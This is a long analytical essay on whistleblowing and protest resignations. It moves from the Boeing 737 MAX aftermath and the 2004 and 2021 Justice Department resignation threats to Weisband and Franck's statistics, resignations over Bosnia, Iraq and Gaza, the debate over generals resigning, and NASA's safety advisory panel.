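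His influence on the criminal case is harder to trace. The FBI interviewed him, but the Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS and pilot training, which was not his main complaint. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, and prosecutors deferred the case. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge granted its request to dismiss the case. Victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene. No court has convicted Boeing or any individual over the crashes.

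On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew off a MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Renton had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. The blowout was much closer to what Pierson had warned about than either crash was, although he had left more than five years earlier. He and Jacobsen testified to the Senate again that April, alongside Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer who had complained about gaps in the 787's fuselage. After the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month and kept that limit until October 2025. Pierson had asked Campbell for something similar in 2018.

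The 2020 law also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel reported in February 2024. Its members included Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. The panel found that employees doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. When Ewbank's complaint became public in 2019, Boeing told CNN that it had "rigorous processes" for considering such complaints and protecting the people who made them.

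## Threatening to resign together: two confrontations at the US Justice Department

The engineers who worried about the 737 MAX mostly raised their concerns one at a time, with people who could not ground the plane. Twice in this century, leaders of the US Justice Department have told the president directly that several of them would resign if he went ahead with his plans. The 2004 dispute was over secret surveillance and the 2021 dispute was over the result of an election, and both times the president gave way.

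An official who threatens to resign will leave if the decision goes one way and stay if it goes the other. Both parts matter, because a president gains nothing by giving way to someone who will leave anyway. If the threat works, the official stays in the job and usually says nothing about it publicly.

### March 2004: the surveillance program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without warrants and to collect phone and e-mail records in bulk. He had to renew the program regularly, and each time the attorney general signed a certification that it was legal. Early in 2004 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows, re-examined the program and could not find an adequate legal basis for parts of it.

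James Comey, the deputy attorney general, described what happened next in sworn testimony, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-495*. The program's current authorization ran out on Thursday, March 11. A week earlier Comey had taken the problem to the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and they agreed on what to do. Hours later Ashcroft went into intensive care, and Comey became acting attorney general. On Tuesday, March 9, Comey told the White House that he would not certify the program.

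On Wednesday evening Comey learned that Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, were on their way to Ashcroft's hospital room. He got there first. Gonzales came in with an envelope and asked Ashcroft for his approval. Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow, explained his objections and said that it didn't matter what he thought, because Comey was the attorney general. Later that night, at the White House, Card told Comey that he had heard reports that a large number of people were going to resign.

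The White House renewed the program the next day anyway, with Gonzales signing in place of the attorney general. Comey wrote a resignation letter and meant to resign on Friday, but Ashcroft's chief of staff begged him to wait until Monday, when Ashcroft might be well enough to resign with him. On Friday morning, Bush spoke privately with Comey for about 15 minutes and then with Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. Bush told Mueller that the department should do whatever it thought necessary to put the program on a sound legal footing.

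It is hard to say exactly who had threatened what. Comey could speak with certainty only for himself and his chief of staff. He believed Mueller would have resigned, understood that Ashcroft's chief of staff would have too, and had never asked the associate attorney general. According to KPBS (2007), Mueller and two other officials declined to dispute his account. Comey would not tell the senators what he had said to Bush, because he feared that a future president would then refuse to see his attorney general alone. In his 2018 memoir, he wrote that he had told Bush that Mueller was about to resign.

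Bush's memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), supports this account. He wrote that the news reminded him of Nixon's firing of Cox in the Saturday Night Massacre, and that he feared the resignations would expose the surveillance programs in the press. Decision-makers rarely admit that a threat moved them, so this is unusually good evidence, although Bush had a legacy to defend and may have wanted to appear prudent.

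### What Bush changed

According to History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*, Bush first tried to keep the program as it was by authorizing parts of it retroactively, which did not satisfy the officials who were threatening to resign. The main concession came about a week after the Friday meeting, when Bush ordered the NSA to stop collecting internet records in bulk, according to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that The Guardian published in 2013. The NSA resumed the collection that July, after a judge on the secret surveillance court approved it.

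The warrantless interception and the bulk collection of phone records continued, and the department resumed certifying the program. Comey's objection was fairly narrow, and he got roughly what he asked for. In TCA Reference Desk's *Trancript & Video* (2007), an unofficial transcript that includes more of his testimony, he says the changes took two or three weeks and that he stayed until August 2005 without reprisals. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that he and Mueller threatened to resign because they thought the program illegal. Comey avoided the word "illegal". When Senator Arlen Specter pressed him, he said that as far as he knew no statute required the attorney general's signature, and that he had concluded only that he could not find an adequate legal basis.

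The public knew none of this at the time. The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, and reporters later described the hospital visit in general terms. Comey's testimony in May 2007, more than three years after the event, was the first eyewitness account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*. The full extent of the bulk collection came out only in 2013. So the threat did a good deal to satisfy the department's lawyers and very little to inform anyone who might have objected to the program itself. (By an accident of dates, Comey spoke within two years of leaving, so he arguably meets Weisband and Franck's test for a protest resigner, over a dispute he had won.)

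### January 2021: the Clark plan

On January 3, 2021, President Trump was considering replacing the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the department's civil division. Trump had lost the November election to Joe Biden, and Congress was to count the electoral votes on January 6. Clark had drafted a letter urging officials in Georgia, a state Biden had won, to call a special legislative session on the results. Rosen and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, had refused to sign it.

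That afternoon Donoghue asked the heads of the department's other divisions, on a conference call, what they would do if Clark took over. He later testified that they essentially all said they would leave. He and Rosen then met Trump in the Oval Office for about three hours. Trump opened by saying that Rosen was not going "to do anything to overturn the election", according to Good Morning America's *Senate report describes Trump, allies' efforts to use DOJ*.

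Donoghue told Trump that all the assistant attorneys general would resign, and perhaps the US attorneys and other senior officials, according to PBS's *Senate report details Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election*. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, called the letter a "murder-suicide pact" and threatened to quit, as did his deputy, Patrick Philbin, who had stood behind Comey in Ashcroft's hospital room 17 years earlier. WITF's *Senate report details Trump's efforts to use DOJ to overturn election results* (2021) says that Trump gave up the idea only at the end of the meeting.

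The two parties on the Senate Judiciary Committee reached opposite conclusions from largely the same testimony. The Democratic majority's staff called its report *Subverting Justice*. The Republican staff's reply, *In Their Own Words* (2021), argued that Trump had not used the department to overturn the election. In a passage that Olson quotes for Fox News, the Republicans say that Trump asked Donoghue, and then Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, whether they would resign. Both said yes. By this account, Trump did not grasp how serious his advisers' concerns were until he heard that they would resign over them, and he then took their advice.

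The Republican reading is generous to Trump, who had been hearing for weeks that the department had found no fraud large enough to change the result. But it does suggest that a threat to resign can inform a president as well as frighten him, since people seldom offer to give up senior posts over a minor disagreement.

Trump kept trying to change the result, and over the next three days he pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes. He also blamed Byung J. Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta, for failing to find fraud. Pak already wanted to leave but had planned to give two weeks' notice, because he worried that a sudden exit might lend credence to claims of fraud just before Georgia's Senate runoffs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Donoghue refused to fire Pak but told Trump that Pak would resign the next day, which he did. Engel told the January 6 Committee, the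 House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, that he stayed until January 20, the last day of Trump's term. The New York Times reported the confrontation on January 22, less than three weeks after it happened.

### Six departures and four

An example with invented numbers shows why the officials needed each other. Suppose an order benefits a president by 5 units and each senior resignation harms him by 1, through bad publicity and lost expertise. If four officials are certain to resign, he goes ahead and is still 1 unit better off. If five are, he is indifferent. If six are, the harm would exceed the benefit, so he drops the order and nobody has to resign.

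He also has to believe them. If he thinks each of the six is 80 percent likely to keep their word, he expects 4.8 departures and goes ahead. With a seventh equally believable official, he expects 5.6 departures and stops.

Suppose one of the six officials values stopping the order at 2 and keeping the job at 3. If the other five hold firm, joining them gains 2 and loses nothing. If two or more of them back down, joining means losing the job while the order goes through. So the official should join only if the chance that the others will all hold firm is above 60 percent, where the expected gain (0.6 × 2) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 3). The others are making the same calculation, so the same six people, with the same opinions, might all threaten to resign or all stay silent, depending on what each expects the rest to do.

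Donoghue's conference call dealt with this problem by letting each division head hear what the others would do. It also helps if someone will leave whatever the others do. Comey told the senators that he "just simply couldn't stay", which was more a prediction about himself than a bargain. If two of the six would leave regardless, the other four need to worry only about one another.

The example treats all departures as equal, but a threat to resign is weakest when it comes from the official who stands in the president's way. Trump already wanted Rosen out, so the pressure had to come from Donoghue, Engel and the others he had not planned to lose. Comey was in a similar position in 2004, when he was refusing to sign, and when he talked to Bush alone, he brought up Mueller's plan to resign.

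Departures can also make the order less valuable. Engel testified in 2022 that he had told Trump nobody would read Clark's letter, because people would notice only that Trump had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks to find someone to sign it. The letter was useful only if the Georgians believed it was the Justice Department's considered view. If mass resignations cut its value from 5 to 2, three departures would be enough to stop it.

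### What makes a joint threat credible

The two cases suggest four conditions for a joint threat to work: a group, a deadline, a decision-maker who fears exposure, and posts that are hard to fill quickly. How hard the posts are to fill depends partly on the time available. Trump had a replacement ready for Rosen, but with 17 days left in his term he could not have rebuilt the leadership of the whole department. In 2004 Bush faced an election in eight months, and a new FBI director would have needed approval from the Senate, where senators would have asked why the old one had left. When posts are easier to fill, a government can keep asking until someone agrees, as the Justice Department did in the Eric Adams case.

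Trump's officials also had little to lose, since their jobs were about to end anyway. That made their threat easier to believe, because the president had less reason to expect them to back down. An actual resignation, by contrast, persuades outsiders when the official gives up a lot by leaving.

These conditions come from threats that succeeded, and threats that presidents ignore are less likely to become known, especially if the officials then stay. But there was one clear failure, in the first two days of the 2004 confrontation. By the night of Wednesday, March 10, a group was ready to resign, the authorization was about to expire, the program was secret, and the officials were as hard to replace as they would be on Friday. Card knew that resignations might be coming, but the White House still renewed the program the next day.

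One explanation is that the threat had not reached the person who could act on it. Card had heard secondhand reports, but Bush, by his own account, learned only on Friday morning that Mueller planned to resign. A chief of staff who disagrees with a threat, or thinks it is a bluff, may not pass it on.

The deadline also worked against the officials. If Bush did nothing, the program would lapse on the same day that bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Renewing it took only a signature, which Gonzales could supply, and the resignations would not come until later, so the White House could renew first and deal with the department afterwards. Bush could still reverse himself on Friday because the renewal was only a document. A rocket launch cannot be reversed, so a threat that reached the right person two days late would be useless in a case like Challenger's.

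Comey had his resignation letter ready on Thursday. Someone concerned only with his own part in the program might have submitted it that day, but then Comey would not have been at the White House on Friday morning to tell Bush about Mueller.

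## Officials who resign over policy: how many go public, and what follows

Comey and Donoghue kept their jobs because two presidents gave way. Officials who object to a war, or to a government's refusal to stop one, usually have less leverage, and those who leave have to decide whether to say why. Published counts of how many go public vary widely, partly because governments differ and partly because the counts use different definitions.

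### Britain and the United States

Weisband and Franck's survey covers officials who resigned in the twentieth century, up to the early 1970s. Shapiro reports their main figures:

| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resigners who went public | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Public resigners who later regained an equivalent or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

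Only 11.8 percent of the American protesters returned to government in any capacity, compared with 35.8 percent of those who resigned quietly. Weisband and Franck concluded that Americans lost their prospects by speaking out, while the British lost very little.

Shapiro gives no headcounts, but they can be estimated from the percentages. The smallest group that fits the figures for American protesters is 34 people, of whom four returned to government and one regained his old rank. At the quiet resigners' rate, about 12 of the 34 would have returned, so the American gap is probably not due to chance. The British percentages fit 42 people who went public, 19 of whom regained their rank, and 36 who resigned quietly, 15 of whom regained theirs. If two fewer protesters had regained their rank, the quiet resigners would have had the higher rate. The British figures therefore suggest that protest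 carried no obvious penalty, but not that it helped.

Weisband and Franck attributed the difference between British and American resignations to how each country's cabinet works. A British minister normally sits in Parliament, keeps the seat after resigning, and can criticize the government from it the next day. The Constitution bars an American cabinet secretary from also sitting in Congress, so one who resigns loses the platform along with the job. Weisband and Franck also thought that American presidents mostly appointed upper-class, corporate "yeasayers". They proposed a constitutional amendment under which every cabinet post would go to a member of Congress, who would keep the seat while serving. Committee chairmen would be ineligible. They also wanted schools to teach Americans to value independent moral judgment.

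Britain also has a rule that pushes dissenters out. According to the Institute for Government, the convention of collective responsibility lets ministers argue freely in private but requires them to support the government's position once it is settled. A minister who can't do that is expected to resign, while an American official can often stay and say nothing. Resignations can also help force out a prime minister, who can't govern without the confidence of colleagues, whereas an American president can lose half the cabinet and stay in office. In November 1990 Geoffrey Howe, the deputy prime minister, resigned over Europe and attacked Margaret Thatcher's approach in a speech to the House of Commons. She announced her own resignation nine days after the speech, which according to Prospect had more effect because it was one of the first major ones televised from the Commons. In July 2022 as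 many as 30 ministers left Boris Johnson's government in five days, and he had to resign as well, though they objected mainly to his conduct, not to a policy.

Career officials lack the advantage of a seat in Parliament. Alexandra Hall Hall, the Brexit counselor at the British embassy in Washington, resigned in December 2019, eight weeks before Britain left the European Union. CNN obtained her resignation letter to the acting ambassador. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Hall Hall 2021) explains her decision at length and discusses other people's cases. The article came out just inside Weisband and Franck's two-year window.

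### Shapiro's objections to the figures

Shapiro argued that the British numbers weakened Weisband and Franck's case. Quiet resigners regained their rank twice as often in Britain as in the United States, so whatever helped British protesters back into office also helped people who had kept silent. He thought the two systems were too different to compare. The British opposition was short of staff and seldom had inside information, so it badly needed dissident ministers, while Congress had its own powers to investigate and block. He also doubted that Britain was as tolerant as Weisband and Franck believed. After Winston Churchill resigned over India policy, party insiders portrayed him as an eccentric and a warmonger.

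The American comparison assumes that protesters and quiet resigners were otherwise alike, but Shapiro thought they differed in character. He argued that protesters were often self-important men who wanted to be president and needed public approval, while quiet resigners were often more open-minded, which might be why presidents wanted them back. He had little more evidence for this than Weisband and Franck had for their view that quiet resigners were protecting their careers.

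A simpler problem is that officials who resigned quietly may have just tired of Washington rather than left over a principle, a possibility Shapiro raised. Those who left because they were tired or wanted more money had no quarrel with the president and would find it easier to return. Measuring how much speaking out hurts an official's prospects would require comparing protesters with people who objected just as strongly but kept quiet. The public record rarely identifies those people, and it did not identify Rotblat as one until 1985.

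Shapiro thought the proposed amendment was worse than the problem it was meant to solve. A secretary might have to run a department of 100,000 employees while representing a district of nearly 500,000 people. An agriculture secretary from a farming district might need to restrict grain sales to the Soviet Union just before an election, when grain prices were already low. The president could also win votes in Congress by promising cabinet posts, or threaten to fire a dissenting secretary in disgrace when it would cost the secretary his seat. This last objection is the most serious, because Weisband and Franck wanted the amendment to restrain presidents.

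### Counting resignations since 2017

Newer American counts use different tests. Clark counts any resignation that came with a sign that the person disagreed with something Trump said or his first administration did. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group and frequent critic of Trump, counts only officials who resigned publicly after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or against their oath.

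Marc Rosenblum, who ran the statistics office at the Department of Homeland Security, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, citing among other things the "war on immigrants". According to The New Republic's *Top DHS Official Quits in Protest Over Trump's "War on Immigrants"*, the department had stopped publishing much of the data he had worked to release. He passes Weisband and Franck's test and would have met Clark's definition, but he would meet CREW's only if someone had asked him to do something he thought unlawful.

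Clark counted 142 people who resigned in protest between the day before Trump's inauguration in 2017 and his last month in office. Only 55 worked for the government full-time. The other 87 had part-time roles, mostly on advisory boards, and gave up much less. After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, 23 Trump appointees, including two cabinet secretaries, resigned when they had two weeks left in their jobs. If all 23 are in Clark's count, they make up more than two-fifths of its Trump appointees.

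CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists 72 officials who resigned in the second term, a count that Common Dreams dates to the first eight months. That is nine people a month, compared with just over one full-time official a month in Clark's count. CREW's number is higher despite its narrower definition, so protest resignations very likely became more common. But 21 of the 72 seem to be technologists at the renamed US Digital Service who signed one joint letter, and the first months of a term may be the busiest. CREW calls the level "without known precedent". Clark also thought her number was much higher than in the past, but she admitted that she knew of no such list for earlier administrations.

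No one has published an updated version of the 8.7 percent. For that, one would need to know how many comparable officials left for any reason, and the totals available for 2026 measure something else:

- Moynihan, in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, reports that the federal workforce shrank by about 280,000 people, or 12.1 percent, between January 2025 and August 2026. Most of those who left in the first year resigned or retired, many under pressure or through a program that paid them not to work.
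- Washington Examiner's *Trump’s second administration experiences highest turnover in recent history* gives 27 departures among Senate-confirmed officials in the first 18 months, against 11 in the same period of the first term. It does not separate out protests.
- Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) puts turnover among the president's most senior staff at 37 percent, again for all reasons.
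- A later CREW tally of more than 600 Justice Department officials includes people the department fired, so it can't be set beside the 72.

It can be hard to decide who belongs on a list of protest resignations. Revolving Door Project's tracker *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own Civil Service Jobs* (2026), last updated in May, includes Brian Morrissey, the Treasury's top lawyer, who resigned hours after the administration announced a $1.8 billion fund that might pay Trump's allies. Morrissey's letter reportedly thanked Trump, and Morrissey did not respond to requests for comment. The tracker also includes Richard Barker, a federal prosecutor in Washington state who left in July 2025. He did not explain until March 2026 that he had been unwilling to bring a conspiracy case against protesters, so a count made in 2025 would have included him among the quiet resigners. Sheri Mecklenburg,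 another federal prosecutor, wrote that she was "retiring under protest" but also that hers was "not a voluntary departure", so her case falls somewhere between a resignation and a dismissal.

In January 2026 several prosecutors in Minnesota resigned after senior officials pressed for an investigation of the widow of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead. Newspapers learned the reason from unnamed sources, and four of the prosecutors declined to discuss it. By Weisband and Franck's test, the prosecutors resigned quietly, although the case made national news.

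Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) responded to those departures by calling every principled resignation "an adverse selection", because the people with integrity are the ones who leave. Hirschman had the same worry, but it assumes that the people who stay do some good. Erica Newland, a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel during Trump's first term, stayed because she thought she could make his orders less harmful by narrowing them. She left in 2018, and eventually concluded that she and her colleagues should have withheld their work altogether. By tidying up the ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, they had made it harder for the courts to block.

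Some officials had more effect by staying. Clark compares Newland with the anonymous intelligence officer who reported Trump's dealings with Ukraine to an inspector general in 2019, through a procedure Congress had created for such complaints. The officer's complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. None of Clark's 142 resigners had a comparable effect.

### Cyrus Vance and the hostage rescue, 1980

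Clark sorts the purposes officials gave for resigning into avoiding participation, dissociating themselves, and acknowledging that staying was futile. Her list doesn't include changing the policy, though most people ask about that when officials resign over foreign policy. Several such cases are well documented.

On April 11, 1980, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was on a short vacation, Jimmy Carter and his other advisers decided to attempt a military rescue of the more than 50 Americans whom Iranian militants were holding hostage in Tehran. Vance got the decision reconsidered on April 15. He argued that a raid could get the hostages killed, that Iran could seize other Americans, and that European allies were about to impose sanctions on the understanding that there would be no military action. Nobody else at the meeting supported him. He gave Carter a resignation letter on April 21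 and said he would leave even if the raid succeeded.

On April 24 the rescue failed because too many of the helicopters broke down, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane in the Iranian desert. The White House announced Vance's resignation on April 28. He couldn't have gone public earlier without endangering the rescuers, so his objection could stop the mission only by persuading Carter, who received his resignation letter three days before the mission and went ahead. Vance had no colleagues ready to resign with him, unlike the Justice Department officials in 2004 and 2021.

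The hostages came home in January 1981 after Vance's former deputy, Warren Christopher, led the American side in negotiations through Algeria. Vance had favored negotiating, but it's hard to credit his resignation for their release. Iran had scattered the hostages after the raid, which made another attempt harder, though the military prepared for one. Iraq's invasion in September 1980 then gave Iran a stronger reason to want its frozen money back. Carter probably would have returned to negotiating even if Vance had stayed.

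### Four diplomats and Bosnia, 1992–93

In the early 1990s, Bosnian Serb forces were driving Muslims and Croats from much of Bosnia, and the United States declined to intervene. George Kenney, who ran the State Department's Yugoslav desk, resigned publicly in August 1992. Three more officials followed in August 1993: Marshall Freeman Harris, the desk officer for Bosnia; Jon Western, an intelligence analyst; and Stephen Walker, the desk officer for Croatia. Harris objected that the department was accepting the forcible break-up of a European state.

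For the next two years the United States and its allies used air power in Bosnia only for small strikes. Then, in August and September 1995, NATO bombed the Bosnian Serb army for about three weeks, and a peace agreement followed in November. The diplomats had wanted something like this, and it is plausible that their resignations helped bring it about. Harris and Walker spent those two years campaigning for Bosnia in Washington. In the summer of 1995 both houses of Congress voted to end the arms embargo on the Bosnian government, by margins large enough to override a veto. Ending the embargo was likely to make the UN withdraw its peacekeepers, and President Clinton had promised American troops to help get them out, so bombing began to look like the less risky choice.

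But Senator Bob Dole had been pushing to end the embargo for years and didn't need the diplomats to persuade him. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, and in August a shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. Croatia's army had also just routed Serb forces inside Croatia. Each of these events probably had more influence than a resignation two years earlier. At best, the diplomats helped keep Congress's attention on Bosnia until events made the issue urgent.

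Kenney later changed his mind and came to oppose intervention. In *The Bosnia Calculation*, a 1995 article in the New York Times Magazine, he estimated that the war had killed between 25,000 and 60,000 people, far fewer than most reports claimed. Later research put the number at around 100,000. His sacrifice was evidence that he was sincere both times, but not that he was right either time. Anyone who had given his 1992 warning more weight because he sacrificed his career for it would have had to decide how much weight to give his opposite opinion in 1995.

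### Iraq, 2003

Three American diplomats resigned publicly in the weeks before the invasion of Iraq, each with a letter that circulated widely. John Brady Kiesling was the political counselor in Athens, John Brown was a veteran of public diplomacy, and Ann Wright was the second-ranking official at the embassy in Mongolia. None had worked on Iraq's weapons, so they could offer judgment and experience but no inside information about the main justification for the war. Congress had already authorized force the previous October, and the invasion went ahead as planned.

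In Britain the decision to go to war was still formally open when Robin Cook, the leader of the House of Commons and a former foreign secretary, resigned on March 17. He told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term, and he was right. The next day 139 Labour members voted for an amendment against the war. About 120 had voted for a similar one three weeks earlier, so Cook's speech can't have moved many more than 20 of them, and some of those must have been responding to the imminent war. The government won easily with Conservative votes.

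Cook had more influence as a minister than he did by resigning. As leader of the House, he had insisted that Parliament vote before Britain went to war, and the 2003 vote became a precedent. In 2013 the Commons voted down British air strikes on Syria, and the government dropped them. The prime minister could have refused to hold that vote, but the precedent would have made refusing difficult.

Clare Short, the international development secretary, said publicly that she would resign if Britain went to war without UN authority. Tony Blair persuaded her to stay with assurances about the UN's part in rebuilding Iraq. She resigned in May, complaining that he had broken them. Two junior ministers, John Denham and Lord Hunt, resigned in March along with Cook. Both later returned to government, Hunt within about two years and Denham to a cabinet post in 2007. Their return fits the pattern Weisband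 and Franck found in Britain, though these are only two cases. None of the three American diplomats returned to the State Department.

Elizabeth Wilmshurst's resignation revealed the most, though by accident. She was the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser and left in March 2003 because she thought the Iraq war unlawful. Her letter became public only in 2005, after a freedom of information request. The government removed one paragraph, which soon leaked. In it she wrote that the attorney general had agreed with the department's lawyers until shortly before the invasion and had then changed his view. His full advice came out a month later, a week before a general election, which Blair won with a much smaller majority. Michael Wood, her superior, gave the government the same legal opinion and stayed. Both testified to the official inquiry into the war in January 2010, and his written advice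 was as useful to it as her letter. By then the dispute was about what had happened and who was to blame, and her resignation had helped to start it.

### Gaza since 2023

Josh Paul worked for more than 11 years in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers. He resigned publicly on October 18, 2023, eleven days after Hamas attacked Israel, because the Biden administration was rushing weapons to Israel without the debate he was used to over controversial sales. Others left the State Department, the Education Department, the Interior Department and the military over the following months, and in July 2024 twelve former officials issued a joint statement.

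In May 2024 Biden held back a shipment of heavy bombs because he did not want Israel to use them in Rafah, a crowded city in southern Gaza. Several officials had resigned by then, but Democrats in Congress, election-year protesters and many others were pressing for the same thing, so the effect of the resignations cannot be isolated. The change was also small. The administration released the smaller bombs in the shipment in July and approved arms sales to Israel worth about $20 billion in August, and Trump released the rest early in 2025. The resigners can claim little credit for the two ceasefires in 2025. The first began in January and collapsed in March, and the second, in October, came from negotiations under Trump.

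Stacy Gilbert's resignation is more interesting for the information she made public. She had worked on a report, required by the White House and sent to Congress in May 2024, on whether Israel was blocking American aid to Gaza. Under American law, a country that blocks such aid faces restrictions on military help. The report concluded that Israel was not blocking it. Gilbert said publicly that senior officials had taken the drafting away from the specialists, who agreed that Israel was blocking aid. That September, ProPublica reported that two government bodies responsible for aid had reached the same conclusion in writing before the report went out. Gilbert had been right about a fact that members of Congress could act on, but they did not cut off the weapons.

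In Britain, Mark Smith, a Foreign Office official who had worked on arms exports, resigned in August 2024 over sales to Israel. Two weeks later the government suspended about 30 of some 350 export licenses. The new Labour government had already ordered a review of the licenses in July, soon after it took office, so the suspension may not have been a response to his resignation. It did not cover parts for F-35 jets that reached Israel through a shared international supply.

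### Should generals resign in protest?

Many American scholars of the military oppose resignation in protest by senior officers, and Feaver is among the firmest. They argue that elected civilians have the right to choose a bad war plan, and that voters can punish them for it. The historian Richard Kohn, quoted in Just Security, thinks a general who resigns in protest has moved from advising on policy to trying to make it. On this view, even a quiet resignation is wrong, because the press will probably find out and treat it as a protest. In 1997 Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, retired a year early while the defense secretary was deciding whether to punish a general over a deadly bombing in Saudi Arabia. Fogleman said little, but people took his retirement as a protest anyway.

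The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) argues that generals and admirals should resign publicly on rare occasions, when something threatens the foundations of their profession. It answers officers who say they are too valuable to leave by arguing that an institution that would fail without one person has already failed. It also stresses that resigning in protest costs officers later increases in retirement pay. In June 2020, Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drafted a resignation letter after appearing in uniform with Trump near the White House, where police had just cleared away protesters. He decided to stay and resist from inside, and did not tell the public about the letter or the plan.

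Feaver and others who oppose resignation have to explain why it is worse than what officers already do. In 2009 someone leaked General Stanley McChrystal's request for more troops in Afghanistan. White House officials felt pressured, and the administration then sent most of the troops. The leaker suffered no penalty and took no public responsibility. A general who resigns gives up the job, takes responsibility publicly, and can't do it twice. But if officers came to admire resignation, it might become a routine way to pressure presidents, who would then choose generals for their loyalty. Public deference to the military makes this risk more serious. *No Right to Be Wrong* (2021) reports a June 2019 survey which found that Americans do not accept that civilians have the final say on the use of force. If voters tend to side with generals over presidents, a general's protest is harder to treat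 as one more opinion.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Feaver writes about policy disputes, such as how many troops to send. The Strategy Bridge addresses something like an attack on the constitutional order, and officers already have a duty to refuse illegal orders. The two sides disagree mainly about the cases in between, such as a lawful war that an officer is sure will be a disaster.

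### Do resignations change public opinion?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a resignation in protest changes what people think of a policy. The nearest research is about officers who speak up without resigning. Golby, Feaver and Dropp's *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018) reports survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, in which only some respondents learned what senior officers thought of a proposed military operation. It concluded that officers can "nudge" opinion under certain conditions. Their earlier report, *Listening to the Generals* (2013), found that military opposition lowered support for using force by about 7 percentage points, while endorsement raised it by about 3.

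A 7-point drop would take support for a policy from 53 percent to 46, which politicians would notice. But the respondents had just read about the officers' views, and the survey included no reply from a president. In a real dispute, many people would never hear of the resignation, and others would hear the government's reply along with it.

*Danger Close*, Robinson's 2018 Stanford dissertation, compared three ways officers can oppose the president: public statements by serving officers, leaks, and criticism by retired officers. Robinson expected these objections to influence people partly because serving officers stand to lose something by making them. He found that they did influence respondents, regardless of the respondents' party or the president's. If that is the reason, a resignation should have more influence, because the officer gives up more.

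However, another of his experiments suggests the opposite. When retired officers took part in party politics, respondents thought less only of those who supported the opposing party. A protest resigner could easily be seen that way, because the president's supporters have an incentive to call the resigner a partisan.

Evidence on how resignations affect governments' popularity is mostly about scandal. Dewan and Dowding, in *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity*, used British data to separate the harm done by an embarrassing issue from the effect of the minister's resignation over it. Because ministers don't resign at random, Dewan and Dowding used ministers' ages as an instrument. Age affects whether a minister goes but should not otherwise affect the government's popularity. They found that popularity recovers after a resignation. This makes sense when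 the minister was the problem, but when Cook left Blair's government, the policy he objected to was still there, and voters had also learned that the cabinet was divided.

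## Resigning as a body: scientific and safety advisory panels

Most of the people on Clark's list of protest resignations from Trump's first term held part-time posts, usually on advisory boards. An advisory board is a group of outsiders who advise an institution on a subject such as drug policy or spacecraft safety. Members typically meet a few times a year and keep their main jobs.

An advisory panel gives an institution expertise it may lack and an endorsement, because the institution can tell the public, a legislature or its customers that independent experts have looked at its work. The members get access and a hearing but no power to decide. The institution can reject their advice or not ask for it.

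When members of an advisory panel resign together, the institution immediately loses their endorsement. It loses their expertise only until it finds other experts, which may not take long. The resignations threaten the decision only if the law requires the panel's advice or the institution badly wants to be seen to have it. Each resignation is weaker evidence of a strong objection than a career official's would be, but resigning as a group partly makes up for this, since a dozen people with different employers are unlikely to share a private grievance.

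### NASA removes most of its safety panel

Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its nine members could examine any part of NASA and reported once a year. Its record was mixed. In 1995 the panel complained that NASA was treating the shuttle as a mature vehicle, which "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps" (reprinted in Cowing's collection of press extracts, *September 2003*, 2003). But in 1996 it approved NASA's plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003). Three years later another review found that cost-cutting was eroding the program's ability to manage risk.

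In March 2002 the panel warned that work on the shuttle's long-term safety "had deteriorated" because of tight budgets. The next month its chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle. He said his concern was not for the present flight, the next one or perhaps the one after that. Three more shuttles flew safely before Columbia's last mission.

By then NASA had removed five of the nine members and two consultants, according to *NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety* (Broad and Hulse, 2003), published two days after the accident. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, was so upset that he quit. A NASA spokeswoman said the removals had "nothing to do with shooting the messenger". She said NASA had changed the panel's charter in April 2001 to require rotation, and that those who left had served an average of 12 years.

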